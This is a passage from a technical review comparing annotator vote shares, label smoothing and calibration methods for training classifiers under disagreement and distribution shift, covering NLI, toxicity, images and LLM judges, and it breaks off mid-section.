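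Accuracy did improve for networks that started out weaker. RoBERTa-large rose from 74.7% accuracy with hard labels to 78.4% with vote shares, while the best smoothing reached 75.2%. A version of DeBERTa not previously trained on this task rose from 68.4% to 73.9% with vote shares, while the best smoothing reached 69.6%. In both networks, smoothing again left the entropy correlation close to the hard-label figure. So votes can improve accuracy too, but a network that has already learned the task well from hard labels may gain little accuracy from them.

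### Clear and disputed pairs

To see where smoothing fails, Kohli divided the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed. These are the KL divergences:

| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

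With three classes, ε = 0.3 gives every pair the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and ε = 0.5 gives (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). If a network reproduced these targets exactly, raising ε from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the divergence from 0.11 to 0.02 on a pair that split people 62–25–13, but raise it from 0.22 to 0.41 on a pair where everyone agreed. In practice, ε = 0.5 beat vote shares on the most disputed third of pairs, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large. The difference between vote shares and ε = 0.3 on the most disputed third could be due to chance.

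The components of the Brier score show the same pattern. Smoothing with ε = 0.3 cut the reliability term from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. Vote shares improved both, bringing reliability to 0.005 and resolution to 0.171. About 70% of the gain from vote shares therefore came from reliability, which smoothing also improves, and the rest came from resolution.

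Kohli's claim that resolution measures exactly what entropy correlation captures is too strong. A network gets high resolution mainly by telling entailment from contradiction, which the hard-label network already did. The small rise in resolution shows that the network trained on vote shares separated the pairs somewhat better by how people voted.

A network trained on votes has an advantage when it is tested on votes from the same people, so Kohli trained on 80 votes per pair and tested against the other 20. Training on vote shares still gave the highest entropy correlation, 0.577, compared with 0.417 for the better of two smoothing strengths and 0.425 for hard labels. All the figures are lower than before, at least partly because 20 votes measure disagreement less precisely. ChaosNLI records only the totals for each class, so the split presumably divides the votes without separating the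 people who cast them, and someone who voted on many pairs may be on both sides. The split rules out fitting the noise in particular votes as the explanation for the gain, but it doesn't test the network on a new population of annotators.

### How many annotators are needed

Few projects can afford 100 votes per item. Kohli drew smaller samples of the votes for training and measured how much of the improvement from hard labels to 100 votes remained:

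| Votes per pair | KL divergence | Share of gain | Entropy correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the majority class, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Entropy also depends on how the remaining votes divide, and three votes give little information about that. If people split 80–20 on a pair, three votes will all agree 52% of the time. If they split 60–40, three votes will all agree 28% of the time, so a more disputed pair can easily look clearer than a less disputed one. Across the dataset, the entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty.

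The 81% also overstates what the three votes contribute, because smoothing gets more than half of the KL gain with no extra votes. The entropy correlation is better evidence that a few votes are worth collecting, because it was 0.569 with three votes per pair and 0.489 with the best smoothing.

Adding a small constant to each class's vote count can partly compensate for having fewer votes. Without it, a class that nobody in the sample chose gets a target of zero. With ten votes per pair and a third of a vote added to each class, KL divergence fell to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 votes. Entropy correlation also rose, though not significantly, and stayed below its value with 100 votes.

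Kohli kept the number of pairs fixed, so these results don't show whether a project should buy more labels per pair or label more pairs. *Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) kept the total number of labels fixed by replacing 10,000 training pairs that had one label each with 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs that had ten each. KL divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.203 on the half of ChaosNLI that comes from image captions, and from 0.799 to 0.179 on the half that covers ten genres of speech and writing. Dividing the same number of labels into five, ten or twenty per pair made no difference.

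When labels were scarce (15,000 in total), the exchange lowered accuracy on the caption half from 66.8% to 62.4%, measured against the dataset's older labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few different examples.

Corrected labels also need a separate control. In their main experiment, accuracy on the multi-genre half rose from 60.4% to 69.0% against the new 100-vote majority but fell from 67.0% to 64.6% against the older five-vote majority. The network may have learned how the new annotators judge such pairs as well as where they disagree. The main comparison includes no network fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs with majority labels, which would have separated the two effects.

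### Corrected labels and softer ones

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio included that control in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026). They argue that earlier reports of higher accuracy from human soft labels, including Peterson and colleagues' results on photographs, may partly reflect corrected labels.

They collected new labels for about 3,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and about 2,500 from a synthetic version. The synthetic images blend two digits, and their original labels come from a classifier's probabilities. About six people judged each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. In one version of the soft labels, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes", so someone who answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributed two thirds to 7 and one third to 1. They then averaged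 these distributions over the annotators.

The new votes changed the top label of about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones. The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. Comparing the original labels with the new majority gives the effect of relabelling, and comparing the new majority with the soft labels gives the effect of softness. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, judged by the new labels:

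| Test images | Relabelling | Softness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Each range covers the three networks. Relabelling mattered a lot on synthetic images that people found clear, because many of their original labels looked wrong to people. It can't explain the whole gain, since soft labels added at least four points on the synthetic images even when the top label was right. On MNIST, the gain from softness was often small compared with the variation between runs.

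The relabelling figures for the synthetic images combine the effects of two changes. The original labels were probability distributions, so replacing them with the new majority label corrected the top label but also turned a soft target into a hard one. The effect of correction alone could be larger or smaller than the figures in the table.

Softness had a clearer effect on the predicted probabilities. For LeNet on disputed MNIST images, KL divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On images people agreed about, it was about 0.18 with all three, so the soft labels lowered confidence where people disagreed without making the predicted probabilities worse elsewhere.

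The synthetic labels offer a rough test of whether any softer target will do, because they vary from image to image but don't come from people. For one of the networks, the correlation between its confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with the human majority label and −0.10 with the synthetic distributions. Soft labels that follow the wrong pattern evidently don't make a network's confidence match human uncertainty. However, these correlations come from the last epochs of training, and researchers normally take such measurements on the training images, so the correlations may partly reflect how well the network fitted its targets.

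Pavlovic and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of soft targets from that of corrected labels. But they did not train a network with label smoothing, so some of the benefit of soft targets could still come from generic regularisation. This is plausible for the images on which people agreed, since those votes give the network no disagreement to learn from.

### When smoothing appeared to be enough

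Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kohli's. They argued that a well-calibrated network already captures human disagreement, so projects can avoid paying to collect votes. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on ordinary hard labels, then fine-tuned it on about 36,000 further pairs with five votes each, using hard labels, smoothed labels or vote shares. They also tried temperature scaling in place of the fine-tuning.

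They tested all of these on ChaosNLI. Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the output equals the vote shares and has a fixed upper limit:

| Method | Distance, captions | ECE, captions | Distance, multi-genre | ECE, multi-genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.261 | 0.151 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Smoothed labels | 0.233 | 0.029 | 0.255 | 0.018 |
| Vote shares | 0.192 | 0.051 | 0.276 | 0.204 |
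| Temperature chosen on validation data | 0.227 | 0.109 | 0.290 | 0.226 |
| Temperature chosen on ChaosNLI | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.233 | 0.030 |

Even on these measures, the results for smoothing are mixed. Training on vote shares came closest to the human votes on the captions, while smoothing and the best temperature came closer on the multi-genre pairs. Wang and colleagues picked the temperatures in the last row, 2.0 and 4.0, on the test data as an illustration, and they acknowledge that this is not a valid way to choose them. With temperatures chosen on validation data, rescaling was worse than training on vote shares on both halves.

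The smoothing also needed to be strong. The target for the labelled class was 0.8 on captions and 0.6 on multi-genre pairs, under a rule that sets the target somewhat higher than the network's accuracy. The rule requires an estimate of accuracy on the new data. With a more usual target of 0.9, smoothing produced predictions further from the votes than vote-share training did on both halves.

The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with Kohli. Wang and colleagues measured calibration, accuracy and distance from the votes, and Kohli also found that smoothing considerably reduced that distance. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the network was more uncertain about the pairs that people disputed more, and Kohli found that smoothing did not help with this. A network can move closer to the votes on average just by becoming less confident about everything.

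Zhang and colleagues had seen this a year earlier. On ChaosNLI, smoothing and temperature scaling cut KL divergence by about 40–60%, but the smoothed network was no longer confident about any pair, even those on which people agreed. It also spread its probability over the wrong classes. People tend to hesitate between neutral and either entailment or contradiction, but rarely between entailment and contradiction. Whichever of entailment and contradiction was less popular got 3% of the human votes on average, but 6% of the smoothed network's probability, and 4% of the network's probability after training on ten votes per pair. Distance measures hardly penalised these faults, and even heavier smoothing improved the scores further.

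The two studies also used different training data. Kohli trained and tested on the disputed pairs of ChaosNLI. Wang and colleagues excluded those pairs from training and used pairs from the ordinary datasets, where people agree far more often. A network trained on vote shares from such data learns to be fairly confident. On the multi-genre half, the vote-share network had an average confidence of 79% but an accuracy of 58%. Strong smoothing helped here because it lowered confidence regardless of the training votes.

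Other ways of lowering confidence bring similar gains. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2022) found in *Distributed NLI* that dropout, ensembles and recalibration all helped models match the distribution of human judgements.

### Why smoothing harms the ranking of doubtful cases

Smoothing can also make confidence less useful for finding errors. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain this through the gradient of the loss. Since the gradient for each logit is the output minus the target, replacing a hard label with a smoothed one adds

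ε · (1[k is the labelled class] − 1/C)

to this gradient. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so smoothing holds back the logit of the labelled class and slightly raises the others. If the network predicts the labelled class, this lowers its confidence in a correct answer. If it predicts another class, the same change leaves it more confident in a wrong answer than a hard label would have.

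Suppose a two-class network gives a comment a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and ε is 0.1. If the label is "toxic", the gradient shrinks from −0.10 to −0.05, which halves the push towards a higher toxic logit. If the label is "not toxic", the gradient falls from 0.90 to 0.85, so the correction is slightly weaker. Over training, these two effects bring the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together.

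A network that matched every smoothed target exactly would not have this problem, because smoothing lowers high probabilities without changing their order. The argument depends on networks fitting some kinds of input better than others, and they usually fit shifted inputs badly.

Xia and colleagues tested this by mixing 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. They accepted only the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, about 9,100, from a 50-layer ResNet trained on photographs:

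| Smoothing | Sketches accepted | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| ε = 0.1 | 1,666 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| ε = 0.2 | 2,280 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| ε = 0.3 | 2,362 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Smoothing lowered the error rate over the whole mixture but raised it severalfold among the predictions a user would trust most. A vision transformer showed the same pattern less strongly. Accuracy and even calibration can therefore improve while the ranking of doubtful cases gets worse. The paper's evidence from text is thin. Smoothing also worsened the ranking in a small experiment on film reviews, but that experiment used an unusually large ε of 0.6.

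They largely repaired the damage by replacing confidence with a normalised logit. The method subtracts the mean from the logits and divides the largest one by their overall size:

max(v) / (Σₖ |vₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where v are the centred logits and the exponent p comes from validation data. In the smoothed networks, wrong predictions tended to have a larger top logit than right ones with the same softmax confidence. The softmax ignores this difference, but the normalised score uses it and ranks those predictions lower. Normalisation made little difference to networks trained on hard labels. It also can't help a toxicity classifier with two softmax outputs. The two centred logits are always equal and opposite, so the score is the same for every comment.

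The gradient argument gives a different result for vote shares. Replacing majority labels with vote shares changes nothing for comments whose annotators all agreed, and it limits the majority class's logit more as disagreement grows. Confidence should therefore fall mostly on disputed comments. If the classifier also makes more of its errors on those comments, as Bisharat and colleagues found for cyberbullying, training on vote shares should improve how well confidence ranks errors. This is an inference, because Xia and colleagues did not train on vote shares and Kohli did not measure that ranking.

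### What the controls leave untested under shift

In Kohli's second dataset, DICES, at least 58 people judged whether each of 990 conversations with AI systems was safe or unsafe. Three votes per conversation again captured more of the gain in KL divergence (90%) than in entropy correlation (62%). Kohli trained a new network on DICES and tested it on other conversations from the same set, so the experiment doesn't test shift. It also had no smoothed labels, so it can't show whether smoothing would have done as well on safety judgements.

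Only Wang and colleagues compared vote shares with smoothing on a new kind of text. They fine-tuned networks on general text and tested them on 1,422 sentence pairs about patients' medical histories, labelled by doctors. ECE was 0.069 with smoothing, 0.154 with vote shares and 0.241 with hard labels. Accuracy was 61.9%, 60.5% and 61.4% respectively, differences small enough to be chance. A temperature of 1.6 lowered the vote-share network's ECE to 0.070, so most of its disadvantage came from being too confident overall. Each medical pair has only one label, so nobody could check whether the network's predictions identified the pairs doctors would disagree about.

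The sketch experiment measured ranking under shift, but it compared smoothing only with hard labels. Peterson and colleagues tested vote shares on shifted photographs, but their main comparison was with the original labels and did not include smoothed targets.

A cleaner test would be to train four versions of one network with the same majority labels but different targets: hard labels, smoothed labels, vote shares, and vote shares shuffled among items with the same majority. Shuffling would keep the average softness of the votes but remove the information about how much annotators disagreed on each item. Testing all four versions on new texts, each labeled by many new annotators, would show whether that information helps beyond the training data.

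## Whether the gain survives a change of texts or annotators in subjective tasks

In the few direct tests, soft labels and calibration losses mostly improved a classifier's probabilities under shift and left its accuracy about the same. Only one study changed the annotators of a subjective task between training and testing, and its accuracy findings changed between versions. None of the studies below changed both the kind of text and the annotators in a subjective task, although a toxicity classifier faces both changes when it moves from news comments to game chat.

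### What new annotators change

When the annotators change, a network trained on vote shares has learned the old pool's opinions, which may be wrong for the new pool. Consider two comments and two classifiers. One classifier has learned the old pool's vote shares exactly, and the other gives the old majority's label a probability of 0.99. The losses below are the average cross-entropy against the verdict of a random member of the new pool:

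| Old pool: toxic | New pool: toxic | Loss, vote shares | Loss, majority label | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 0.73 | 2.54 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.86 | 3.69 | 0.50 |

Both classifiers call both comments toxic, but most of the new pool would disagree, so the choice of labels affects the loss but not the accuracy. On the first comment, the old pool was split, which keeps the vote-share classifier's confidence at 0.60 and its loss close to the lowest possible. On the second, the old pool mostly agreed, so there was little sign in its votes that other people would see the comment differently. Vote shares should therefore help most where both pools are divided, mainly by improving the probabilities.

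If the new pool of annotators is stricter or more lenient about everything, the developer can fix the problem by using a small labelled sample to choose one constant to add to the toxic logit. Lowering the logit by 1, for example, turns a probability of 0.60 into 0.36. Temperature scaling can't do this because it never changes the predicted class. But one constant would not be enough for the pools that Goyal and colleagues studied, whose ratings differed in both directions.

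A change of annotator pool also affects classifiers that abstain. Khurana and colleagues decide when a classifier should abstain by measuring the distance between the crowd's label distribution and the classifier's. In the example, a rule based on the old pool's votes might pass the first comment to a moderator. It would probably let the classifier answer the second with 0.90 confidence, although 80% of the new pool would reject that answer. The developer needs ratings from the new pool to notice this disagreement.

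### Four language tasks with crowd votes

The most direct test of soft labels under shift is a study that Wright and Augenstein first posted in December 2022 and revised in 2023 and 2025. In the 2023 version, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on crowd votes for four tasks and tested it on data from a different source:

| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment: does one sentence follow from another? | 800 sentence pairs with ten votes each | Sentence pairs from a newer dataset |
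| Medical relations: does a sentence state a cause? | 975 sentences from biomedical abstracts | 1,126 sentences from news articles and scientific papers |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 1,000 tweets with at least five votes per word | 3,914 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Toxicity | News-site comments, with ratings from the pools that Goyal and colleagues recruited | Other comments from the same collection, with ratings from its original annotators |

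Toxicity is the only highly subjective task, and the only one in which the texts come from the same source and just the annotators change.

The researchers made soft labels in four ways. Two use the vote counts directly, either as shares or through a softmax. The other two use statistical models that assume each item has one true class. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each annotator gives each label to items of a given true class. MACE estimates how likely each annotator is to label carelessly, for instance by always giving the same answer.

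The statistical models often output probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose both classes are equally common, and five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. A 4–1 vote then gives the majority class a probability of 0.985, compared with a vote share of 0.8. The models treat disagreement as error, which makes more sense for labeling parts of speech than for labeling toxicity.

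Wright and Augenstein also combined the four kinds of soft label in four ways. One method averaged them. Another found the distribution with the smallest total divergence from all four, which they expected to be less sensitive to one outlying method. The other two did the same after softening the labels with fitted temperatures.

They compared the results with those from two kinds of hard label. One was the majority vote of the same annotators. The other, which they call gold labels, came from experts or, for toxicity, from the comments' original annotators. The original annotators also supplied the toxicity test labels, so a toxicity classifier trained on gold labels faced no change of annotators.

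On toxicity, training on the new pool's majority votes gave an F1 score almost 20 points lower than training on the original annotators' labels. Since both are hard labels, this gap shows the effect of changing the annotators. Soft labels from the new pool closed much of the gap, but those based on vote shares or softmax did significantly worse than those from the two statistical models. The best results therefore came from labels that treat disagreement as error, which gives little support to the view that disagreement is the right training target.

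No method was best on every task. The softmax labels worked well for entailment and medical relations but much worse for toxicity, while the statistical models showed the opposite pattern. Combining the labels gave more consistent results. In part-of-speech tagging, gold labels alone gave the best F1. Wright and Augenstein suggest this is because researchers made the gold labels by correcting the output of a tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the same source as the test sentences. The crowd labelled the tweets from scratch, seeing only three words at a time.

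For entailment and medical relations, soft labels beat even the gold labels, but the results varied widely between runs because the training sets were small. An early version of the study, in Wright's doctoral thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), used only five runs for toxicity, compared with twenty for the other tasks. The 2023 version used twenty runs for toxicity too.

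### The final results

The title of the 2023 version refers to out-of-domain generalisation, but Wright and Augenstein (2025) make a narrower claim in the final version, *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*. They replaced the medical task with photographs, training on the votes of CIFAR-10H and testing on CINIC-10. They increased the number of soft-labelling methods to seven, kept only plain averaging to combine them, and trained ten networks per method instead of twenty. They also dropped the comparison with classifiers trained on gold labels.

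These are the results for majority votes, plain vote shares and the average of all seven methods:

| Task | F1, majority | F1, vote shares | F1, average | Log-loss, majority | Log-loss, vote shares | Log-loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 60.7 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 0.596 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 69.8 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.687 |
| Toxicity | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 0.459 | 0.613 | 0.440 |
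| Photographs | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 0.527 | 0.488 | 0.500 |

Averaged labels gave the lowest log-loss of any method on all three text tasks, but on entailment they improved on majority votes by only 0.001. None of the F1 differences between the two is large compared with the variation between runs. On entailment, the standard deviation of F1 was 10 points with majority votes and 8 with averaged labels.

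On toxicity, the averaged soft labels lowered the log-loss from 0.459 to 0.440 and left F1 unchanged. This means the typical probability of the correct label, measured by the geometric mean, rose from 0.632 to 0.644. The gain is small, but about twice the standard deviation between runs. The study's significance tests appear to compare only the soft-label methods with one another, so they don't show whether soft labels beat majority votes.

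Wright and Augenstein fitted a temperature to half of the test data, measured log-loss on the other half, and averaged the result over five such splits. They therefore corrected every classifier's overall confidence with labels from the new domain before comparing the classifiers. If a soft-label classifier still has a lower log-loss at the same F1, it probably distributes its confidence better between clear and doubtful comments. This would be an improvement in ranking, which they did not measure directly.

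Training on plain vote shares gave the worst log-loss on toxicity, 0.613, even though the vote shares matched the original annotators' labels better than the averaged labels did (a log-loss of 0.462 against 0.487). A few bad runs may explain much of the classifier's worse score, because the standard deviation between runs was 0.10, about ten times as large as for majority votes.

The Dawid–Skene labels gave the highest toxicity F1, 71.1, which was significantly better than any other soft-label method. Two other statistical models, MACE (64.0) and GLAD (60.6), did much worse than majority votes. GLAD estimates each annotator's skill and each item's difficulty. Wright and Augenstein advise against methods based on annotator skill or item difficulty for subjective tasks. Such a method can discard a legitimate minority view if it gives less weight to people who often disagree with the rest. The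 Dawid–Skene model estimates a separate pattern of answers for each person, which may let it adjust for someone who uses the label "toxic" more freely than others. That could explain its advantage, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### Why the versions disagree

The 20-point gap in the 2023 version no longer appears in the final one. There, majority votes reached an F1 of 68.3, between those of the best and worst soft-label methods, so the averaged labels had no F1 deficit to make up. The final version doesn't include a classifier trained on the original labels, so it can't show how much the change of annotators reduced performance.

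In both versions, the top label by vote share agreed with the original annotators on 78.4% of comments, so the underlying votes were probably the same. The researchers had switched to different software for both statistical models, and agreement rose from 73.3% to 75.6% with Dawid–Skene and from 73.1% to 78.1% with MACE. MACE went from one of the better methods for toxicity to one of the worst, so its 2023 result evidently depended on implementation details. The software change doesn't explain why majority votes did so much better, since they require no statistical model. The earlier recovery of F1 is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

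### Overconfidence after training on votes

Soft labels also did not remove overconfidence under shift. In a separate calibration test, Wright and Augenstein averaged the logits of each method's ten networks without temperature scaling. Every classifier was highly overconfident on entailment. Most were also overconfident in part-of-speech tagging, but the one trained on softmax labels was mainly underconfident. Labels averaged across methods gave the lowest ECE on photographs and about the same ECE as the best individual methods in part-of-speech tagging.

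For toxicity, they compared each classifier's probabilities with the original annotators' vote shares, using the distribution error that Baan and colleagues recommend. Classifiers trained on softmax, Dawid–Skene or MACE labels matched the votes almost exactly on many comments but were far off on more of the others. We would expect this from near-certain outputs, which fit unanimous comments well and disputed ones badly. Classifiers trained on vote shares or the averaged labels had smaller errors overall. Plain vote shares therefore did well against the new people's votes, although they had the worst log-loss against the majority label.

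On photographs, Wright and Augenstein's network gained only 0.1 points of F1 from vote shares, while the networks in earlier work by Peterson and colleagues gained one to two points of accuracy on their nearest and most distant test sets. Two differences may explain the smaller gain. Peterson and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while Wright and Augenstein used a pretrained vision transformer, which may have left less for the votes to add. The test was also easier for the transformer than it looks, because CINIC-10 contains photographs from ImageNet, on which it was pretrained.

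Training settings tuned on familiar entailment data generally made both F1 and log-loss worse on the new data, so the researchers used standard settings instead. None of the classifiers was trained on smoothed labels, so some of the gain in log-loss could come from softer targets of any kind.

### Facial expressions in distorted photographs

Recognizing facial expressions is also subjective, because one person may see anger where another sees contempt. In *FER-C*, Neo and Chen (2023) tested calibration training on three collections of face images. They distorted the test images in 17 ways, such as blurring them or lowering the contrast, at five strengths each. They trained the networks on clean images with hard labels, so the experiment tests whether calibration training brings robustness but does not test training on annotators' votes.

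Neo and Chen argue that a heavily distorted face should not keep a fully certain label, so they made soft labels for the test images. For two of the collections, they began with ratings of how pleasant and how intense each expression was, and used a statistical model to estimate the probability of each emotion. They mixed these probabilities with the original hard label. They then mixed in a uniform distribution with weight

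α = (1 − 1/C)(1 − v)²

where C is the number of emotions and v is the image's visibility, which is 1 for an undistorted image. With eight emotions, α is 0.01 at a visibility of 0.9 and 0.22 at a visibility of 0.5. For the third collection, RAF-DB, they skipped the first step because its labels already included mixed emotions.

They trained five networks normally and then retrained them with two calibration losses. One extends focal loss. The other penalises a class's logit if it falls more than 10 below the largest one. These are averages over the five networks on the distorted images:

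| Collection | F1, ordinary training | F1, calibration losses | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, calibration losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 52.8 | 52.6 | 14.8% | 9.8% |
| AffWild | 20.5 | 22.3 | 34.3% | 12.2% |
| RAF-DB | 65.4 | 66.2 | 23.2% | 13.9% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all 15 combinations of network and collection. F1 barely changed on two of the three collections. On the third, AffWild, F1 rose no more on distorted images than on clean ones, where it went from 22.6 to 24.9, so the gain is not evidence of better robustness. Distortion lowered F1 on the three collections by about 5, 2 and 9 points with ordinary training, and by about 5, 3 and 9 points with the calibration losses.

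In a separate comparison on distorted RAF-DB images, focal loss alone produced most of the improvement. The five networks' average ECE was 32.5% with cross-entropy, 24.0% with focal loss and 21.4% with both calibration losses.

The soft labels also make part of the result easier to achieve. Neo and Chen found larger gains in log-loss on distorted images than on clean ones for all three collections. But on distorted images they measured log-loss against labels that become softer as the distortion gets stronger, which favours any method that lowers confidence. They checked the labels in a user study, but the labels come mostly from a formula, so a network that scores well against them may not have learned how people would disagree about a blurred face. The main comparison includes no temperature scaling, so we can't tell from it whether retraining the networks was necessary.

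A further experiment randomly changed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels before training to test the effect of wrong labels. The calibration losses lowered ECE on distorted images in 39 of 45 comparisons. Accuracy usually changed little, but average accuracy on AffWild fell from 47.1% to 44.4% when 10% of the labels were changed. Random changes are a poor model of annotator disagreement, because people tend to disagree about particular faces and confuse particular emotions.

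### Disputed posts are not a new domain

Another way to look for a benefit is to test classifiers on items that annotators dispute. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo did this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* with HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one BERT model on hard labels and another on soft labels. Both models were right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and about 58% of the posts where they disagreed.

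The disputed posts come from the same collection as the others, and the same process produced their labels. They are a harder group within one distribution, so the 22-point fall is not evidence about distribution shift.

Disputed posts also have less reliable reference labels, which lowers measured accuracy even for a perfect classifier. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call each of many posts hateful and 40% would call it offensive, and three randomly chosen people label each post. A classifier that knows the true shares always answers "hateful". When the three people agree, they choose "hateful" 77% of the time:

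0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77

When they split 2–1, the majority chooses "hateful" only 60% of the time:

(3 × 0.6² × 0.4) / (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.60

The classifier's accuracy is therefore 17 points lower on the disputed posts, although all the posts are equally ambiguous and it interprets them equally well. In real data, disputed posts are also more ambiguous on average, which widens the gap.

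The difference between the two groups can still matter under shift, because a new website may have more disputed posts. With the HateXplain figures, accuracy would be about 76% if a fifth of the posts were disputed and 69% if half were, even if the classifier's accuracy within each group stayed the same. A study that compares accuracy on two websites should check whether annotators disagree more on one of them.

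Soft labels could still be useful on disputed posts despite this result. A model that learns a 2–1 split as probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 still predicts the majority class, so its accuracy may not improve, but its probabilities should. Muhumuza and colleagues compare the hard-label model with a third model, which predicts each annotator's label separately. On errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts, average confidence was 0.71 for the hard-label model and 0.50 for the third model. But the third model also made more errors. Its accuracy fell by 28 points from agreed to disputed posts, and it was right on only 24.5% of disputed offensive posts.

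They also found that 42.6% of all disagreement fell on the boundary between hateful and offensive posts, compared with the third expected if it were spread evenly over the three pairs of classes. They attribute this to annotators' different values, which is plausible, but careless annotators would probably also confuse the two most similar classes most often. Three attempts to improve accuracy at this boundary after the labels had been collected all failed, and they conclude that projects need to collect annotations differently. Accuracy against the majority label is a poor test of that conclusion, because it gives a model no credit for correctly predicting disagreement.

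### The results side by side

The table compares ordinary training or majority votes with the soft labels or calibration training in each study. It includes two earlier results, from Wang and colleagues on medical sentence pairs and from Wald and colleagues on toxic comments. The log-loss figures are those after temperature scaling, and a dash means that there is no figure to compare:

| Study | Task | Kind of shift | Accuracy or F1 | Calibration or log-loss | Ranking of doubtful cases |
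|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and Augenstein, averaged soft labels | Toxicity | New annotators | F1 68.3 → 68.1 | Log-loss 0.459 → 0.440 | Possibly better, judging by log-loss |
| Wright and Augenstein, averaged soft labels | Textual entailment | New texts | F1 60.7 → 63.3, within the variation between runs | Log-loss 0.596 → 0.595 | – |
| Wright and Augenstein, averaged soft labels | Part-of-speech tagging | Tweets to news | F1 69.8 → 70.1 | Log-loss 0.712 → 0.687 | – |
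| Neo and Chen, calibration losses | Facial expressions | Distorted images | F1 changed by −0.2 to +1.8 points on average | ECE lower in all 15 comparisons | – |
| Wang and colleagues, vote shares | Medical sentence pairs | New texts and annotators | Accuracy 61.4% → 60.5%, possibly chance | ECE 0.241 → 0.154 | – |
| Wald and colleagues, calibration in every domain | Toxicity | None: known demographic groups | Accuracy 63.7% → 80.4%, of which 13.3 points from ordinary recalibration | – | – |
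| Muhumuza and colleagues, soft labels | Hate speech | None: disputed posts | About 58% with either kind of label | – | – |

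## Safety classifiers and language models as judges

AI developers now use language models to make many contested judgements. Some models act as judges, which compare two answers from a chatbot, and others as guard models, which decide whether an answer is safe to show. The findings from smaller classifiers partly apply to these systems. Training usually improves their probabilities, sometimes on new data too. Gains in accuracy under shift are small or hard to attribute. None of the studies below compares a model's probabilities with human vote shares on new texts.

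### Judges that predict a split vote

A judge model usually reads a question and two answers and names the better one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability that a random person would prefer answer B. They used reinforcement learning, which samples outputs from a model and makes those with higher rewards more likely. Each training pair had one label, y, which was 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. A judge that stated the probability p received the reward

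R = 1 − (p − y)²

or 0 if its output contained no valid probability. The squared term is half the two-class Brier score.

A single label can't reveal a probability, but the average reward depends on one. If a share p* of people prefer B, the expected reward is

1 − p*(1 − p)² − (1 − p*)p² = 1 − p*(1 − p*) − (p − p*)².

Only the last term depends on the judge, and it is zero when p = p*. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that outputs 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, one that outputs 0.5 gets 0.75, and one that outputs 1 gets 0.70. A judge rewarded only for naming the preferred answer would get the most reward by always choosing B.

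A judge could still memorise each pair's single label and get the full reward by stating a probability of 0 or 1, so training needs enough similar pairs for their labels to average out.

Li and colleagues compared two ways to spend 50,000 labels. One judge learned from 50,000 pairs with one label each, using the Brier reward. The other learned from 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, using ordinary supervised training to write out the vote share. They tested both on 1,000 other pairs from the same collection, each with ten labels:

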